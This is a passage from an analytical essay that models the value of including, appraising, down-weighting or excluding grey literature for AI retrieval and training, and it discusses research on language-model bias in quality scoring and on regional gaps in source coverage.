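| 50% | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 95% | 40% | 0.38 | 4.75 |
| 60% | 95% | 1.26 | 36 |

Appraising documents by coin toss is never better than both alternatives. If the appraiser is lenient, keeping 95% of the sound documents but rejecting only 40% of the unsound ones, exclusion becomes the better choice for many more questions. At $h = 8$, for example, the original appraisal is worth 8 units, but the lenient one is worth −19.5.

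Language models seem more likely to be lenient than strict. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) confirms earlier findings that they are reluctant to give academic papers low scores. They may also miss the flaws that matter most. *Automating Quality Assessment* (2026) compared AI and human appraisals of observational studies and found fairly good agreement, with a median F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect), but agreement was lowest on whether researchers had adequately followed up participants. Corvane's survey has this fault, because it leaves out customers who cancelled.

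Good writing is also becoming a less reliable sign of quality. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), complex writing usually goes with better peer-review outcomes in papers written without AI, but with worse outcomes in papers written with AI help. A developer therefore shouldn't assume 80% accuracy. People could score a sample of documents to estimate the true error rates, much as a third author independently scored 20% of the grey sources in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026).

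The best choice also depends on how many documents are unsound. If 20 of the 40 were unsound, appraisal with 80% accuracy would be best for $h$ between 0.25 and 4, so exclusion would become the best choice at a much lower $h$.

Appraisal takes effort, which narrows the range of $h$ over which it is the best policy at both ends. If the effort of appraising each document offsets a tenth of the good that a sound one does, the total loss is 4 units, and appraisal is best only for $h$ between 1.25 and 10. If the loss is more than 0.45 units per document, appraisal is never the best policy.

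### Where down-weighting and labels fit

Giving every grey document the same reduced weight $w$ makes the result worth $w(30 - 10h)$. Full weight is best when $h$ is below 3 and zero weight is best when $h$ is above 3, so in this simple model a uniform penalty on grey literature is never the best policy. It could still be a reasonable hedge for a designer who doesn't know $h$.

Down-weighting works better when the types differ in quality. Suppose the 40 documents are 20 government reports, 18 of them sound, and 20 white papers, 12 of them sound. A system that down-weights white papers enough to push them all out of the results keeps 18 sound documents and 2 unsound ones. Appraising all 40 documents keeps 24 sound ones and 2 unsound ones, but down-weighting is better if appraisal takes more than 0.15 units per document. A designer could also accept the government reports and appraise only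 the white papers. This would halve the number of appraisals and keep, on average, 27.6 sound documents and 3.6 unsound ones.

Labelling a document only as "not peer reviewed" has much the same problem as a uniform penalty. If the label makes readers ignore 30% of the sound documents and 30% of the unsound ones, the effect is the same as a weight of 0.7. A label has to help readers tell sound documents from unsound ones. Suppose a note about each study's methods leads readers to ignore 60% of the unsound documents and only 10% of the sound ones. They then use 27 sound documents and 4 unsound ones, which is better than unlabelled inclusion if $h$ is above 0.5 and better than appraisal with a cut-off if $h$ is below 1.5. These percentages are invented, and a developer would have to measure them with real users.

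### Null results and shared errors

The example gives exclusion a value of zero, which assumes that the remaining journal articles give an unbiased answer. But publication bias keeps many null results (findings of no clear effect) out of journals. If this bias does 6 units of harm, exclusion is worth −6, and appraisal is better until $h$ reaches 15. The threshold rises most in fields where much of the evidence is unpublished.

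Appraisal can also bias the average without changing the number of sound reports it keeps. Suppose 20 of the 30 sound reports found no effect and the other 10 found an effect of 0.30, so the average is 0.10. If appraisal keeps 16 of the reports with no effect and 8 of those with an effect, the average doesn't change. If it favours reports that found an effect, and keeps 14 with no effect and all 10 with one, it still keeps 24 reports, but the average rises to 0.125. A developer who measured only the error rate would miss this bias.

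Unsound documents from one industry often share the same error. If appraisal judges each of the 10 unsound documents independently, the chance that six or more get through is about 0.6%. But if all ten repeat Corvane's figure, they all get through whenever the appraiser misses the flaw in the survey, which happens 20% of the time. An average of two documents get through in both cases, but the shared error is far more dangerous if several agreeing reports are enough to change the answer.

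The University of Sussex's *Grey Literature Guide* advises readers to compare evidence from diverse organisations. This comparison wouldn't help if the organisations were all vendors quoting the same survey. Excluding grey literature avoids the problem only if the industry hasn't also published the claim in a journal.

### Small publishers, other languages and poorer countries

An appraiser with an overall accuracy of 80% can be much less accurate for some publishers than for others. Suppose 20 of the sound documents come from well-known organisations and 10 from little-known ones. An appraiser that keeps 90% of the first group and 60% of the second keeps 18 and 6, or 24 of 30 overall. If the unsound documents split in the same proportions and the appraiser rejects 80% of them in each group, using it is better than including everything when $h$ exceeds 0.375 for the well-known organisations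 and 1.5 for the little-known ones.

Some evidence suggests that language models make errors of this kind. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini ten papers from a leading journal, changing the authors' names and attributing each paper to Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities in the same states. Papers attributed to the less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field, although the text was identical. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and less certain, so such a bias may do more harm when sources are ranked than when a lenient cut-off excludes only the weakest.

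Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities from the model. For grey literature, a system could appraise the methods without seeing the publisher's name and check for vested interests separately. Hiding names may not remove all differences in scores. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a finding that scores vary with the first author's country even when the model isn't told the country. The papers may also differ in quality, so this variation doesn't prove bias.

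A model can also mark down a publisher because it doesn't recognise it. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama model gave one website a low credibility rating because it couldn't find any information about the site. The rating happened to match the one from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news sources, but the same reasoning would penalise any small institute the model hadn't heard of. The model also gave the Bluegrass Institute, a US think tank, a low rating because of its ideology, although Media Bias/Fact Check rates it highly. Media Bias/Fact Check is itself an imperfect standard, which *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) calls contested and "Anglophone-centric".

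Even a check for fabrication can be unfair. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Google's Gemma gave higher "written by AI" scores to economics papers from unranked journals than to papers that AI had written.

Human appraisers may have similar problems. *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Guidelines, Protocols, and Health Care Standards*, on palliative care, notes that the AACODS questions about authority and significance depend on subjective judgement. In *Strengthening national public health institutes*, a document from the African Union and the Africa Centres for Disease Control scored 0.51, while all but eight of the documents scored at least 0.8. One low score doesn't show bias, since the document may have described its methods poorly. But agencies with few staff may often leave out details of their methods, and it is hard to tell from a checklist whether a study was poorly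 reported or poorly done.

Many documents never reach an appraiser. Overton, a database of policy documents, covers 193 countries and territories and 74 languages, but acknowledges in *How international are your sources?* that it has only a limited number of documents from some countries. Overton says elsewhere that it can collect only what governments put online. North America and Europe supply about a third of its documents, and Africa supplies the fewest of any region.

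AI search may add to this imbalance. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four language models about events in nine countries in *Web search in Latin America*. For people searching from their own country in the local language, 41.3% of the news sources from search engines were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the language models. The models were older, some were small, and the study covered news, not policy reports. Domestic sources were generally more common in countries with more registered websites, so a small online presence probably puts government reports at a disadvantage too.

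Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's GDP and the scores that training filters gave its pages, so the pattern isn't simply a divide between rich and poor countries.

Excluding grey literature would be especially harmful for some questions about poorer countries. *Community-based rehabilitation for people with psychosocial disabilities in low- and middle-income countries* is a systematic review of grey literature alone, so an assistant that read only journals would have the review but none of the documents it reviewed. Local evidence may also be hard to find through official citations. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2025) analysed 1.2 million government documents from 185 countries and found that governments in the global South cite foreign material more often, while richer countries tend to rely on domestic expertise. An assistant that ranks sources by how often governments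 cite them could repeat this pattern.

One remedy is to match the standard to the question. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) tests scores based on an article's value to Mauritius instead of a general definition of quality from the global North. Relevance to Mauritius doesn't make a study reliable, so a system should keep the two scores separate. It should also treat "unknown" as missing information. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's scheme gives unknown sources a lower prior than blogs, in effect counting the missing information against them.

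Sources in other languages should be easier to deal with. The IPCC requires an English summary or abstract for them, which makes sense for an international team of authors. An assistant that can translate the document needs a summary less, though a developer would still need to check whether the assistant appraises reports equally well in each language.

### The same policy in training and in retrieval

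In retrieval, a designer can vary the policy by question. Suppose $h$ is 0.5 for half of the questions and 15 for the rest. A system that can distinguish the two groups includes all grey literature for the first and excludes all of it for the second, averaging 12.5 units in value. A designer who must use one policy for every question does best with appraisal, which averages 8.5.

A developer filtering training data is in the second position, because the filter runs before anyone has asked a question. Filtering is also hard to undo. If the filter removes the school meals report, the developer has to train the model further, or train a new one, to include it. In retrieval, the developer can restore a document by adding it back to the index.

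Including a document in training can be just as hard to reverse. When an agency withdraws a faulty report, an index can drop it the same day, but a model may keep what it learned, with no label showing the source. Retrieval can supply a sound report that training left out, but it can't reliably remove a false claim the model has learned. This seems to favour stricter filtering in training, though a single report usually has very little influence among trillions of tokens, and claims that many documents repeat are a bigger danger.

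Developers would therefore do better to trace and group repeated claims than to delete grey literature as a class. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that the developers of RefinedWeb, a web corpus, used no quality filter and instead spent more computation on strict deduplication. The survey left open whether quality filters help. Later comparisons found that good filters raise test scores, but those tests hardly cover what grey reports contain. Developers who filter should keep the deleted documents and record why each one failed, so that they can use them to train the next model if the rule turns out to be wrong.

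Retrieval errors can also persist if a system updates its own weights. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted their priors after each of ten questions, using simulated feedback that was always correct. The prior for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. The prior for blogs stayed at 0.50 because no blog reached the top five results, so the system received no feedback about them. At the start, a blog post had to be 80% more similar to the question than a government report to rank above it. By the end, it had to be 99% more similar.

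Keeping grey literature in a separate collection makes it easier to decide how to treat it for each question. Dimensions, a research database, leaves grey literature out of its main publications index but gives subscribers a separate set of policy documents. An assistant could search such a collection for a question about a city's school meals and leave it out for a question about a drug dose, while still consulting regulators' files. It would first have to recognise which questions are high-stakes, which isn't always easy because a patient may ask about a dose casually.
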